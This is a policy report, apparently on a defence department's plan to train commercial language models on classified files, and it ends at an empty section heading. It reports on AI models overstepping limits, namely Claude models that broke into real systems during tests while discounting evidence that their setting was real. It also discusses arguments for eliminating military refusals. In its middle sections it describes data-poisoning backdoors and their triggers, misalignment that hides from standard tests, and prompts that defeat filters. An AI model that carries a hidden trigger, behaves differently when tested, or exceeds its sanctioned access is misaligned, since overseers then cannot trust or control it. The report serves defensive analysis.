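Adapters reduce the number of parts from 1,024 to ten. Staff train one adapter on each compartment's files and leave the company's original weights, W, unchanged. When a user logs in, the system checks the user's approvals and adds only the matching adapters:

W_user = W + Σ BᵢAᵢ, for every compartment i that the user may see

Someone approved for the second and seventh compartments would use W + B₂A₂ + B₇A₇, and the other eight adapters would stay in storage. All ten would take up about 4 gigabytes, at about 400 megabytes each.

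*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on about a million web pages from 21 sites, treating each site as a restricted group. It gave four models the first half of a page and measured how well each predicted the second half. The measure was perplexity, or 2^L, where L is the average surprise per token in bits. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

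| Model | User has access | User has no access | Three adapters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1,456 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 43.0 |

Without access, the pages became much harder to predict, as intended. The last column shows what happened when software chose the three adapters that seemed most relevant to each page. The right one was among them at least 93 percent of the time, yet three of the four models did worse than when they couldn't use the right adapter at all. The software had also learned from samples of every group's pages, so on a classified network it would need its own protection.

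Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to serve a user who has access to two groups of files. They measured how far the share of exactly correct answers dropped when the system loaded the wrong group's adapters. A large drop means that approved users got correct answers that others did not. On short factual questions, an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score dropped 20 percentage points when the system ran both adapters and averaged their effects, 18 points when it merged them in advance, and 59 points when it used a new adapter trained on both groups' files together.

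Training a new adapter for each combination therefore works best, but it requires 1,024 adapters. Storing them would take only about 410 gigabytes, but training them would still take roughly two-thirds as much computing as training full models, because every token must pass through the whole model.

A plausible fix for the interference between adapters has not worked so far. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested whether adapters interfere because they push the weights in overlapping directions. Merging adapters with a method that accounts for those directions gave almost the same results as plain averaging, which suggests that the interference arises later, as the model's layers process the combined changes. They describe their system as a way to combine knowledge, not to strictly isolate it.

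Intelligence analysts often need to combine information from different compartments, such as an intercept in one and a satellite image in another. Alabdulkareem and colleagues, a team at MIT that included a member of the US Space Force, tested a simpler version of this problem, in which a model had to write queries that drew on two or three separate databases. Existing ways of combining adapters did poorly. The team got better results by running each fine-tuned model separately and, for every possible next token, keeping the highest score from any model. This suits queries in which each word comes from one database, but it may not help with a conclusion that depends on two reports at once.

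They also point out that one set of files may contradict another by design, to protect a secret. If one compartment holds a cover story and another the truth, a model that combines the two adapters might give the cover story to someone entitled to the truth.

A model that combines adapters can also reach conclusions that need tighter protection than any of the files used to train those adapters. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new, but no adapter would carry a label for such a conclusion.

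### Models built from separately trained parts

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, tried to prevent interference by training the parts to fit together. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the procedure:

1. Ai2 trains a 7-billion-weight model on public text and freezes it.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second set of layers, called an expert. The owner trains the expert on private files while it works alongside the frozen layers.
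3. The owners hand over their experts but keep their files.
4. Ai2 joins the experts into one model, in which a small component called a router chooses which experts handle each token.

Staff withdraw an owner's data by removing that owner's expert and its entry in the router. In the test, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

This design would help with another difficulty in the March plan, the need to gather many offices' reports in one place. Each office could train an expert in its own accredited facility and share only the weights.

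With separate experts on mathematics, code and educational text, the average score rose from 36.9 for the public model to 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored slightly lower, 46.3, with the same amount of computing, but higher, 51.5, with twice as much. Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41 percent over the public model, but the overall average for their full version, with seven private experts, rose only from 42.4 to 52.4, or about 24 percent.

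Shi and colleagues also tried to extract the mathematics texts. They gave each model the start of 10,000 documents and ten tries at writing the rest of each one. The expert trained on those texts nearly reproduced 1.6 percent of them, and the joined model 0.7 percent. The public model, which hadn't trained on them, nearly reproduced 0.1 percent because some texts are easy to guess. At 0.7 percent, a joined model would nearly reproduce 7,000 of a million secret reports. That would do little harm if the system loaded the expert only for people allowed to open the reports, but Shi and colleagues still recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

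The joined model is also large, with 37 billion weights, 20 billion of which it uses for each token. Each private expert was trained on 50 billion tokens. A company would have to let the Department add experts to its model. Shi and colleagues tested the method only on Ai2's own models, which are much weaker than the leading commercial ones.

### Weights reserved for sensitive knowledge

Another method steers sensitive knowledge into a few chosen weights during training so that staff can switch those weights off later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) applied it to virology in a model with 700 million weights. After the removal and some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology text, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary educational text.

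Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Training text labeled sensitive changes only the reserved weights. For text labeled safe, the program turns the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabeled text can change any weight. After training, setting the reserved weights to zero removes most of the sensitive knowledge.

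One experiment used a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, and treated biology as the secret. After the weights reserved for biology were removed, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn the subject, as many as a model never trained on biology or related subjects. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, needed only 50. Reserving the weights required the equivalent of 5 to 6 percent more computing.

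Another of their tests would matter most to an agency with badly labeled files. A smaller model was trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish standing in for the secret data. When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled, the unreserved weights learned only as much Spanish as ordinary training would teach from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialize in Spanish, they learned most of the unlabeled Spanish too.

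Shilov and colleagues suggest that one training run could produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The Department could use such a pair, but telling Spanish from English is much easier than telling one compartment's reports on a ministry from another's. And the method worked on models trained from scratch, whereas the March plan starts with a company's finished model.

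### Filters and models trained to withhold

A filter is a second program that checks each answer before the user sees it. It might search for protected names, or use another AI model to judge whether the user may read the answer. Filters are the easiest remedy to add because the company doesn't have to change the shared model, which keeps all its knowledge.

Suppose 10,000 people each ask 100 questions a day, and one answer in 10,000 contains another office's secret. That makes 100 leaks a day. A filter that catches 99 percent of them misses one a day. If the filter also blocks 1 percent of harmless answers, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. These figures are invented, but when leaks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even if the filter is accurate. Whoever reviews an alarm needs permission to see the secret, and the filter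 needs its own list or model of every office's secrets to recognize them.

An insider can try to get around the filter, for instance by asking for the answer in code. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier research in which determined attackers defeated such filters. Written instructions to the model are even weaker because, as Jayaraman and colleagues note, cleverly worded questions can override them.

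Engineers can also make the model itself respect permissions, instead of checking its answers. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle signal to each question that depends on who is asking, and train the model to give sensitive information only when the signal marks an authorized user. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no training and adjusts the model's internal numbers while it answers. The paper justifies this method by arguing that nobody can cleanly divide a model's weights by level of access without damaging its general abilities. That objection is fair for a model that has already learned everything together, but adapters are separate from the start. With either method, an unauthorized user's question still goes to a model that holds the secret.

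### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any single record. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M(D) is the model that comes out of training on D. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models.
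- S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would name a certain official as a spy.
- Pr is the probability of getting a model in that set.
- ε, or epsilon, limits how much one record can change that probability. The number e is about 2.718, so ε = 0 would allow no change except δ.
- δ, or delta, is a small extra allowance, which engineers set close to zero.

Suppose that training without a certain report has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that names the spy. At ε = 2, adding the report can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million (e² times the original), plus δ. The training program enforces this limit by capping how much each record can change the weights and then adding random noise.

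Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) is the best example of a whole language model trained this way. It has a billion weights and a privacy guarantee with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. It detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but found some in all the earlier Gemma models it tested.

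VaultGemma also knew less. It scored 11.2 on a trivia test, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3, a model of the same size with a newer design and without this protection. The team puts VaultGemma's overall usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that, on AI topics, an average of 43.2 percent of VaultGemma's claims were true, compared with 51.9 percent of Gemma 3's. Some of these gaps may come from other differences between the two models.

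A fact repeated across many reports gets little protection, because the limit applies to one record at a time. If k reports contain the same fact, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). For 20 reports and ε = 2, that is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Multiplying a one-in-a-million chance by that number gives far more than 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out the model revealing the fact, though the model might still not do so. VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately, although the same document could appear in the training data up to seven times.

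The Department could treat all reports about one spy as a single record. Someone would then have to find all of them, including those that describe the spy but don't give a name. The model would also learn much less from these reports, because the cap would apply to the whole group.

Perfectly protecting each record would still not protect a compartment. Alabdulkareem and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides individual records while the model learns the overall trends, and in a secret collection the trends can be secret too. A model might never repeat an intercepted message, but how much it knows about a ministry might still reveal that the United States is intercepting the ministry's communications.

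Differential privacy would interfere less with learning to recognize vehicles in radar images, where thousands of examples show the same pattern, than with learning a fact from one report. The Department would also need it only for the classified training, since the company's original data presumably contains few secrets. But the method works best with very large batches of data. VaultGemma's training used batches of about 518,000 sequences, and an archive of 10 billion tokens would fill only about 19 of them.

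### Removing a secret after a mistake

If staff discover that a report from the wrong compartment was in the training data, they can try to remove what the model learned from it with unlearning methods, which change the weights again. One method trains the model to predict the report badly. Another, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), scrambles the model's internal representation of the subject.

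Removal usually stops a model from showing the knowledge, but the model still holds much of it. *SoK* (2025), a survey, cites a test in which attackers without access to the weights recovered 54 percent of the removed knowledge by adding specially chosen text to their questions. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few examples of the removed or related material brought all the knowledge back, while fine-tuning on unrelated examples did not. The Department would have to watch for removed knowledge returning if it later trained the same model on new reports about the same ministry.

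Newer unlearning methods have not solved the problem. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best at first let the most removed knowledge return after fine-tuning. One model's accuracy on the removed subject was close to guessing after a method called RMU was applied, then rose by 28 percentage points after fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.83 for the next best, but it also did worse when the model was trained again on the removed material.

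The most encouraging result is from November. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned models on a tenth of the removed material, and a model treated with one of the new methods stayed close to one that had never seen any of it.

Most of these attacks require changing the model's weights, which ordinary users of a classified network would not be able to do. Testers would, and they could adapt the method in *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), where the attacker fine-tunes the model on question-and-answer pairs that the model itself wrote, without learning which answers are correct. Testers could therefore look for buried secrets without first knowing them.

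The Department may not need unlearning, which researchers developed largely because retraining a commercial model from scratch takes months. Under the March plan, staff could delete the faulty model, remove the report from the training data, and train a fresh copy of the company's original. Training would take 1,000 chips about three hours, based on the earlier estimate for 15 million pages, and the new model would then need testing. If the Department used adapters, staff would retrain only the affected one. In Fleshman and colleagues' experiments, an adapter had less than 0.1 percent as many weights as the main model. Staff would also have to destroy every saved copy of the old version, and they could not take back answers that people had already read.

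### Walls built on labels

An adapter protects a compartment only if it is trained on the right files. If staff mislabel 1 percent of a million reports, 10,000 go to the wrong adapter or model. On an ordinary system, someone who notices the error can change the label and restrict access to the file, but a model already trained on the file needs retraining. A single report also often contains paragraphs with different classifications, so staff may have to split reports before training.

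The Pentagon admits that its classification labels are poor. Lawrence reports that an Air Force notice in August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Hundreds of officials have the authority to classify information in the first place, and many rely on outdated guides.

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the AI classification pilot on 5 October, and it is due to begin within six months. The Air Force's top civilian official will run the pilot, which will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the single official reference for the Department's original classification decisions. The Department did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

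Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told DefenseScoop that automation could correct labels that are too strict or too loose. He also warned that it could make mistakes faster and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many separately released facts.

Better labels would help every remedy that separates files, but ACME is mainly about how to classify information. An engineer cannot tell from a correct Top Secret label which analysts need a report for their work, so the Department would still need accurate records of compartments and approvals. An AI tool that made the same mistake across thousands of files could do more damage than scattered human errors, because the mislabeled files might all end up in one adapter.

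### The standard for classified computers

| Leak | Most suitable remedy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question brings out another office's secret | Separate models or adapters, with a filter as a backup | Files with the wrong label |
| An insider keeps asking until a secret appears | Separate models or adapters | Anything the insider may already open |
| A user combines harmless answers | Separate models or adapters, which limit the material | Conclusions drawn from permitted files |
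| A thief takes the weights | Adapters in separate storage, trained with differential privacy | Patterns and repeated facts in the stolen adapter |
| A secret file enters training by mistake | Deleting the model and retraining | Answers that users have already read |

On an ordinary classified computer, software checks a user's approvals before it opens a file, and the user can't change the result by rewording the request. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson wrote that such a check must happen every time, resist tampering, and be simple enough to verify.

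Filters, differential privacy and unlearning can make a leak less likely, but they don't rule one out. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that access control needs a safeguard that does more than lower the probability of a leak.

Separate models and adapters can meet it in principle, and so can a model like FlexOlmo if the system removes forbidden experts before the question arrives. The system then checks a short list of who may load what, and the answer comes only from weights that no forbidden file has changed. Jayaraman and colleagues prove this for their own designs, assuming that users can't alter their credentials and that each file is in the right group. No public test has shown that this guarantee holds for a leading commercial model on a classified network.

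Meeting the standard also limits what the Department gains from training, because the model can use only files that its user could already get through a document search.

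## Whether the trained model would behave as intended

Keeping classified compartments perfectly separate would protect the Department's secrets but would not make the model's answers trustworthy. Training changes how a model behaves as well as the information it contains. In January, Hegseth said that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", but whether he was right depends on how bad the imperfections could be and whether anyone would notice them in time.

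### Text that an adversary wrote

The people an intelligence agency watches write much of what it collects, including messages intercepted from foreign officers and documents captured from militants. Some of them know that Americans may read their words, and spies have long planted false reports for one another to find. Until now, a planted report did harm only if somebody believed it. If it enters a training set, it could change the model even if no analyst ever took it seriously.

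This is called data poisoning. Its most worrying form creates a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger, and then it does what the attacker wanted.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a large archive would dilute the danger from poisoned documents. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and three runs of every combination of settings. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the rest on about 10 or 40. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

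The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but corrupting it took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data.

They averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in all. That would be about 630 pages of the 15-million-page archive in the earlier example. A foreign service that knew the Americans were reading one of its channels could send that much in routine messages.

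The March plan concerns further training of a finished model, and Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern there. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger appeared. Whether the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Poisoning an intelligence archive would probably be harder than it was in these experiments. Gibberish output is easy to detect and of little use to a spy, and the experiments don't show how many documents it would take to plant a subtler behavior. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives a company's later safety training, though further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. The risk also depends on the training method. If the model learns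 to predict raw intercepts, the adversary wrote all the text it learns from. Training on questions and answers would give the adversary less control, because a cleared analyst would write the answers the model learns to give.

An adversary could set off a backdoor more easily than an ordinary hacker could. Doing so usually requires access to the model, but a model that sorts intercepts reads whatever the adversary sends next. A planted report in a document library can also mislead the answers that draw on it, but retrieval is safer in that staff who discover the report can delete it, whereas a poisoned model needs retraining.

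### When clean data strengthens the poison

One precaution is to train a test model on a suspicious batch of files and see whether it misbehaves. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a way this test can wrongly clear the files.

Researchers told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

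Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task (continuing a list of numbers) with the name. Training can't tell which of the two goes with German, and mostly links it to the task. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name. In a simplified model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

- L is how much of the hidden trait the trained model shows when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1.
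- nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1.
- a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

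An intelligence archive contains thousands of clean reports that closely match the format of any planted one. Staff would therefore have to test a model trained on the whole mixture as well as check batches separately.

A foreign service could not easily copy the German experiment, because the poison came from the same model that later learned from it. But the effect also appeared when the poison came from elsewhere. In one test, a small image classifier learned from handwritten digits, some with a white patch in the corner and a false label of 7. When the team added 9,000 clean digits, the share of other patched digits that the classifier labeled 7 rose from 9.8 to 60.5 percent. Software that identifies vehicles in satellite images also learns from labeled pictures, though an attacker would need some way to corrupt the labels.

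These results come from small models, and nearly all the language experiments trained only adapters. The German backdoor also needed about 500 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source before mixing data, but they have not tested this. Removing them could be harmful in intelligence work, because a report's source is often the best guide to whether it is true.

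### A narrow lesson with wide effects

Training can also go wrong without interference from an enemy. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and it began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money.

In the experiments, the bad conduct was usually in the answers that the model learned to give. Intelligence files are full of lies, threats and plans to kill, but an analyst who accurately summarizes a bomb plot is behaving well, so training a model on such summaries may not teach it to misbehave.

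The broadest comparison so far supports that distinction. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight downloadable models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They then tested each model for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and help with weapons of mass destruction, using 3,202 test items and leaving out any on the subject of the training. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

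shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion weights | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.079 | 0.425 |
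| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 0.001 | 0.005 |

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained copies on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies hardly changed. That is encouraging for the Department, because it suggests that writing careful answers matters more than choosing harmless subjects. The result is weaker evidence about continued pretraining on raw reports, where nobody has written good answers for the model to learn.

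Results differed between models, and size did not predict them, so a test of one company's model is weak evidence about another's. The two newest models changed least, but the adapters reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual design, which may explain its score. Gemma 4 looks nearly as safe on average, yet if it had deceived people in half the test cases before training, a shift of 0.425 would bring that to 71 percent. Refusal rates moved by less than 7 percentage points on average in every model, so counting refusals would have missed most of these changes. The team ran each combination only once and used AI models as judges.

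The robustness of the effect is still disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Apparent quick fixes mostly disappeared once the paper controlled for answer length. This sensitivity would make the problem harder for the Department to predict, though perhaps also less common than the headline experiments suggest.

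The usual fixes for misalignment can hide it from testers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of its training data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 22.3 percent with only 20 percent insecure code. Training the model afterwards on 10,000 helpful examples did not fully remove the problem.

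A military model might pass every test in plain English but behave differently when a question comes in the format of an intercept or an intelligence report. Nobody has published a test for this. The Department's testers could run one if they have permission to see the real formats and use them in the test.

It may be possible to prevent fine-tuning from causing broad misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 paper, identifies a small set of patterns in a model's internal numbers that accompany such misbehavior. When researchers blocked these patterns throughout fine-tuning, the misbehavior never formed. When they blocked random patterns instead, its rate was 27.5 percent. The Department would need the company's help to do this, and would have to check that the block did not also suppress something analysts need.

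### What fewer refusals would remove

The Intercept reported that the public version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. That refusal is sensible for the public, but it makes the tool useless to a military planner whose lawful job is to rank targets. Administration officials told Axios in February that the military could not work if it had to argue with a supplier about individual uses before or after an operation. A refusal during an operation would be worse, since there may be no time to argue.

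FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models refuse military questions in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions they thought models might refuse as unsafe. GPT-5.2 answered 4 percent of them, while Claude 4.5 Opus, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered about 40 percent. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which stands to gain from the finding.

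EdgeRunner trained its own model on 1.6 million military records, but the model still answered only 3 percent of questions, the same as the OpenAI model it was built on. Training on secret reports might therefore do little to reduce refusals, and the Department would have to reduce them in a separate step. When EdgeRunner did that with its model, the share of questions answered rose to 69.5 percent, while scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent.

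The veterans chose questions likely to provoke refusals, so models refuse less often in everyday use. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Few models refused often, but the refusals tended to be on the questions that mattered most, such as when troops may use force or how they must treat detainees. Ordinary military words like "engage" seemed to cause some of the refusals.

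The same test gives some idea of how well models know the rules. The best model chose the right answer about 95 percent of the time and the weakest 81 percent. Most of the models tested were small or older, and recognizing the right rule among three options is easier than applying it while planning an attack.

A refusal can also stop a request that nobody should carry out, or at least make the user ask a superior or a lawyer. FitzGerald and colleagues argue for zero refusals in closed military models. Their questions were meant to be legitimate, so the results can't show whether a model that stopped refusing them would still decline an unlawful order.

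A target such as the disputed "minimal refusal rates" is a poor one unless testers count refusals of lawful and unlawful requests separately. Suppose, for illustration, that users make 100,000 requests, of which 20 are unlawful. Two models each refuse 100 lawful requests, but the first also refuses 16 unlawful ones and the second only 2. Their overall refusal rates are almost the same, at 0.116 and 0.102 percent, but the first model helps with 4 unlawful requests and the second with 18.

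The Department could answer that commanders and military lawyers exist to stop unlawful orders, and that a model is a bad judge because it can't see what is happening on the ground. This argument is largely right when a person reads each answer before acting. It is weaker for AI agents, which send requests to models on their own, because a model's refusal may be the only thing that gets a person involved.

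### Who could find a fault

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were looking for a system to test AI models. According to Peck, a Defense News correspondent, they wanted one set of equipment that could test any company's model as soon as it came out, on tasks taken from real missions. They also wanted it to simulate failing networks, attack the models automatically with hostile prompts, and compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together.

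That would suit a Department that expects a new leading model every month. The comparison with people is also valuable, because a good model can still perform badly when people use it. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Pentagon program in which test pilots often overrode autonomous aircraft too early because they distrusted the aircraft's unfamiliar tactics.

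Such a system is less likely to find a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a pair of words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 100 million possible pairs, so a tester who tried a million would have a 1 percent chance of finding it. Near misses would probably give no warning, because the poisoned models in the experiments by Souly and colleagues usually behaved normally when a phrase only resembled the trigger. Checking the training data is more promising because the attacker has to plant the text first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. For classified files, only people with the right approvals could do that.

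The Federation of American Scientists memo says that the Department has no standard, enforceable safety tests for AI. It recommends that the Department lead the testing instead of leaving so much to suppliers. The memo proposes adding $10 million to a $10 million budget for testing and research. By comparison, each of the four AI contracts of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million.

Heidy Khlaaf criticized the halving of the Pentagon's operational test office. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, she said the cut signaled a wish to adopt AI without the rigorous checks in place since the 1980s. She doubted that the four companies' models would meet the usual standards for critical military systems, but acknowledged that some experimental contracts do not require such tests. This gives the Department a partial defense, since the 2025 agreements were for prototypes, but that defense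 would not cover a model that analysts rely on every day.

### Outside review after the summer of 2026

Outside researchers discovered most of the faults described above because they could download a model or pay a company to fine-tune one. They could do neither with a model trained on classified data, but some access is still possible. FitzGerald and colleagues keep their military test questions private for security reasons, but let any US service member or civil servant ask to audit them. The Department could similarly clear a few independent researchers to examine a classified model, though they could publish little of what they found.

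The summer's incidents showed why outside scrutiny matters even for the leading companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

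These incidents did not result from training on classified data, and a model that only answers questions on an isolated network could not repeat them. They matter more for military agents that can operate other software. Armed forces hold exercises designed to look like war, so an agent that mistakes a real operation for an exercise could do serious damage. The incidents also show that an ordinary mistake by the people running a test can break its isolation.

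The government's response has been mostly secret. On 3 August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that a consultation had started. Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc" while companies proposed ideas that would let federal contracts continue. That month, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework released.

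Keeping the framework secret is partly justified if it describes weaknesses that attackers could use. But outsiders then cannot tell whether the tests apply to military versions of a model. Even if they do, a test of the commercial version before release would not cover a copy that the Department later trained on classified data.

The White House has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers until it has taken steps to secure American systems, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has the expertise to examine a military model, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.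 President Trump had ordered the national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster, so the center might come under pressure to approve a model it would otherwise delay.

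## Who would control the model and the data in it

The official who described the plan in March said that the Department would own the training data, and nobody disputes that a company owns the model it brings. Training would combine the two in one set of weights, but the official did not say who would own them. Ownership is also only part of control. Under secrecy rules, a company might not be allowed to see weights it owns, and the Department might have a copy but no license to change it.

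### Rights that depend on who paid

When the Department pays for software, the company usually keeps ownership and the Department gets a license. *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition*, a law firm's notice about the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), names three standard levels of rights. Which one applies depends mainly on who paid for the development:

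- Unlimited rights, if the government paid for all of it. The Department may use, change and share the software as it likes.
- Government purpose rights, if both sides paid. The Department may let other contractors work on the software, but only for the government.
- Restricted rights, if the company paid. The Department may run and adapt the software but can share it only in narrow cases.

Software that a company also sells to the public normally comes with the company's ordinary license instead, and this would usually apply to commercial language models.

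These rules fit a trained model badly because they separate software (programs and the material needed to recreate them) from databases. A model's weights are stored numbers, so they resemble a database, but nobody can look anything up in them without running the model.

The funding test also gives odd results. By the earlier estimate, building a 70-billion-weight model takes about 1,500 times as much computing as training it further on 15 million pages of reports. If the Department paid for the further training, it and the company would both have paid for the final weights, but the Department's share of the computing would be less than 0.1 percent. Its main contribution would be the files, which a test based on development costs doesn't count.

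The rules do allow different rights in parts of a product that can be separated, which would help if the Department used an adapter. The company would keep its original weights, W, and the Department could own the adapter. Even after full training, a simple program could calculate the Department's part by subtraction:

ΔW = W′ − W

But ΔW does nothing without W. The Department could own everything that training added and still need the company's license to run the model.

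In an August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI, the Department told contracting staff to plan how they will secure rights to weights and training data if a program will retrain a model. Trope points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of the Department's contracts, that the guide doesn't specify who would do the retraining, which could be the company, the Department or one of the company's competitors. A company may refuse to license the right to retrain its model, or charge heavily for it, because retraining can change what the model is for. In Trope's example, a system designed only for aerial reconnaissance could end up choosing targets for an armed drone.

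The standard rights may not apply to the main AI companies, because their July 2025 agreements were for prototypes and the usual procurement regulations don't govern prototype agreements. Each company's rights therefore depend on what it negotiated.

The Department has a mixed record of securing such rights. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) audited four Air Force programs and found that staff on three could not show how they had decided which data they needed from contractors. One of the four had not consistently written its planned data rights into its contracts. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI program through the Department's rules for buying software. They found weak or missing instructions on managing training data, tracing where a model came from and deciding when to retrain it.

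Joint projects could have even more claimants. Lee's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* describes a 2026 panel on AI at the Energy Department's laboratories. The speakers asked who owns a model trained on classified data from several laboratories when another organization may run the computers and a government office pays. They had no answer. Lee works for a contractor that sells services in this field, but the question is real for any model like Chandler.

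### If the supplier leaves or is excluded

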